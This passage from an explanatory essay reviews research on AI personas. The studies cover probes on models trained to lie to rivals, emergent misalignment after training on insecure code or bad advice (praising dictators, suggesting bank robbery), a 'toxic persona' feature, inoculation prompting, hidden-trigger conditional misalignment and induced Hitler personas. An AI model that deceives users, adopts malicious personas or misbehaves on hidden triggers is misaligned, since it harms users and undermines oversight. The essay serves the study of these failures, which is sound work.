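A probe that reads the expected answer will therefore be wrong about the truth every time the model talks to a rival. In a Gemma 2 model trained to lie to rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the scale used in the table above. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still contained the true value, although the second probe also had more training examples and may have been reading a copy of the number in the prompt.

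Retraining a probe for each context can also create apparent differences. For one version of the instructions to a Llama model, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from another version both scored perfectly with allies. With rivals, the new probe scored 0.080, while the carried-over probe scored 0.986 on the same trials.

The opposite-day control includes cases where the true and expected answers differ, so the Gemma results avoid the simplest form of this problem. But von Klinski and colleagues point out that the usual training data for truth probes never separate the Assistant's beliefs from those of another character the model might be playing.

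Probes are also sensitive to things unrelated to truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that irrelevant context could noticeably change a probe's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and a steadier direction for truth appears only in the middle layers.

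### Whose belief?

Talking about what "the model" believes also assumes one believer. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the Assistant would normally say, but the Assistant is itself a persona. In an exchange quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey asked what the network is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, since it seems odd to say that it realises Kennedy.

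Behaviour alone may not show whether a model believes something or is playing the part of a believer. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish the two. It suggests that testing harmful beliefs would work slightly better, because a model might refuse to act those out.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a particular claim even though the claim is false. Afterwards, the model acted as though it believed the claim only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. It had apparently learned a fact about a character and used it only when playing that character.

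## Can training text imply a persona as a prompt does?

The documents that taught Qwen3-32B a fact about Qwen3 stated it outright. Most training examples only show a question and the Assistant's reply, much as the hospital passage shows Mr Ortiz without describing him. Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, each example is still evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

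A prompt gives a model evidence about the speaker in one conversation, whereas training changes the network and so affects every later conversation. If the proposal is right, training a model in one narrow habit should also give it other traits that people with that habit tend to have. Finding those traits would be evidence for both the speaker link and the output link.

### Insecure code and old bird names

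In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and other chat models on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear after training on secure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance, so most answers were still normal.

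In a result that doesn't involve malice, a model trained on archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was last correct in 1889. Marks and colleagues explain that the training raised the probability the network assigns to the Assistant living in the 19th century. Copying could explain old-fashioned vocabulary, but not an outdated fact about a different subject. However, the network may have inferred only that the text was old, without representing its author.

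### The "toxic persona" feature

Training data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each set made it broadly misaligned. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

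To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for a sample of pre-training text, which gave 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, steered GPT-4o with each, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

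The most powerful of the ten features was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. These steering results are partly due to selection, because the researchers chose features that had these effects. The texts that activate the feature are more informative, because the researchers didn't use them to choose it.

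Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, increased the activity of a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than training on subtly wrong advice did, and led to more satirical answers. The proposal predicts this difference, since someone who is joking is more likely to give absurd advice than advice with a hidden mistake. But the comparison used only one trained model per dataset.

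Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and receives only a score for each. A model rewarded for insecure code sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its private reasoning. It had no examples of bad replies to imitate, so it may have drawn on a character it had already learned.

Nadaf looked for such a character before any harmful training. He ran the same replies through Qwen2.5-14B twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as cautious, so the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. From these differences, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions. Removing them from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate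 at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used a different method and also found a direction that induces misalignment in a model with no harmful training.

These interventions are good evidence for the output link, because directions that distinguish speakers can make a model misaligned. They are weaker evidence about why a narrow lesson spreads. With the directions removed, Nadaf's model also failed to learn the bad advice, so it had no narrow habit to spread.

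### When the user asks for bad code

A more direct test of the proposal keeps the reply the same and changes what it implies about its writer. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

Suppose the Assistant is malicious with probability 0.01 and helpful otherwise. These invented numbers show how one reply with a security hole should change that:

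| What the user asked for | Helpful version writes it | Malicious version writes it | New probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| An example of insecure code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Betley and colleagues tested this by rewriting the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Nadaf did not reproduce this contrast in a smaller model, whose misalignment rate was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

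Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put an instruction that calls for the unwanted trait before each training example, then leave it out when they test the model. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the instruction, models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less emergent misalignment. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not work, so the effect depends on what the instruction means.

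But inoculation also works on traits that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that training changes a network less when the network already gives the reply a high probability, and that the instruction raises this probability. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions protect better when they bring out the bad behaviour more strongly, which fits this explanation. Inoculation can therefore work without the network inferring anything about a speaker.

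In one experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model about two characters, Bob, who speaks Spanish, and Alice, who writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with the instruction "You are Bob." This reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as much as mentioning Spanish directly did. "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals. A model's knowledge of a character can therefore affect what it learns from training, but not reliably.

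### Hidden triggers

Models that pass the usual tests after inoculation may still be misaligned in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational insecure code misbehaved substantially when the test questions contained cues from the training requests. Inoculated models also became misaligned when given harmless instructions that resembled the training instruction, even ones with the opposite meaning.

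Mixing harmful examples with good ones had a similar result. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. It did so 25% of the time when it had to put its answers into a Python template. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

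Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. The fishing trip fits this well, because the user's boredom has nothing to do with poisoned food and the misbehaviour still went beyond recipes. The triggers with the opposite meaning are harder to reconcile with it. An instruction to behave well should make a malicious speaker less likely, so these models seem to have learned to link bad behaviour to the form of the instruction.

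### Stories about AI

Descriptions of AI in pre-training text can also provide evidence about the Assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Two mixtures contained about 1% extra documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action. One question was whether it would make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

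The extra documents covered the same situations as some of the questions, so a model might simply have learned the answers. The researchers therefore kept other questions for which they had written no documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action:

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
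| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples clearly affected behaviour beyond the situations they described, while the bad ones did not. After the same post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

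The model trained on extra documents about bad AI throughout pre-training behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model did. Marks and colleagues' summary, that such documents make the finished assistant worse, is therefore too simple. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, although some other ways of adding the documents did lasting harm. Training on documents about good AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

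### Examples in a prompt

If prompts and training both give a model evidence about the speaker, the same examples should imply the same persona either way. Researchers tested this with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, written as questions and first-person answers. Training a model on these facts can make it answer as Hitler on unrelated subjects. The researchers instead put the facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. The model began to identify as Hitler after about six facts and did so almost every time after 15. Its average alignment score on 38 questions about other subjects fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

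They also tried to reverse the effect of training with a prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same facts, then prompted it with examples of answers typical of an AI assistant. These examples restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. We would expect this drop if training raises the persona's starting weight and the prompt has to outweigh it.

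But text that changes a model's persona in training may not do so in a prompt. Training on archaic bird names changes the persona, while up to 90 examples of them in a prompt had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that prompts work only for characters who are well represented in the pre-training data. That would explain the prompt's weak effect, but it leaves open why training on such names works.

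Another researcher who tried the experiment with 15 facts objected that the model may simply recognise a request to play a part. In one reply, Llama wrote that the user seemed to be compiling a profile of someone. The original group had seen similar replies and agreed that examples in a prompt mostly lead to role play. They argued that this still selects a persona, since many models also take on the character's typical behaviour. The difference, they said, may be whether the model is aware of playing a part. Their early experiments suggested that training makes models adopt a persona more fully.

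*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the objection. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, either as sample replies to continue or as documents to consult. On a broad set of questions, the sample replies raised misalignment by 30 to 32 percentage points more than the documents, which had almost no effect.

The speaker explanation can account for that difference, because a document by somebody else is weak evidence about the Assistant. It fits another experiment less well, where the same advice appeared as the model's own earlier replies in a conversation. Those replies should be strong evidence about the Assistant, yet at most 4.8% of later answers were misaligned. When the researchers also asked Gemini to continue in the same manner, the rate rose by about 45 points. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following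 would predict this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no difference between sample replies and documents.

### Explanations without personas

Emergent misalignment may not involve a persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a geometric version of this idea, in which small changes to the network's parameters in the direction of insecure code quickly destroy safe behaviour but leave general knowledge intact. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice caused about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had.

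*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training damages a model's ability to tell personas apart. When misaligned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently across attempts. This damage could happen alongside a shift towards a malicious persona, and the paper presents it as only one aspect of emergent misalignment.

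Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer the most detailed alternative explanation. They measured how close the original model's activations for each test prompt were to its average activations for the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models instructed to be evil, or given eight examples of evil answers, showed no such consistent pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is generalisation from particular training data, not a switch to a generally evil persona.

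The format of the data mattered too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The direction that controls misalignment also differed between datasets. When a model trained on bad medical advice had its own direction removed, its misalignment fell from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This difference is hard to explain if a single "toxic persona" accounts for every case.

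The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual prompts because Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20. For three of the four training sets, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, which may account for part of the pattern. Most importantly, distance predicts which prompts a model will misbehave on but not how it will misbehave. It doesn't explain why a model trained to write faulty code recommends crimes instead of just making more mistakes. A conditional persona could explain both where the misbehavior occurs and what form it takes, if the network learned what kind of character writes such replies and which prompts call for that character.
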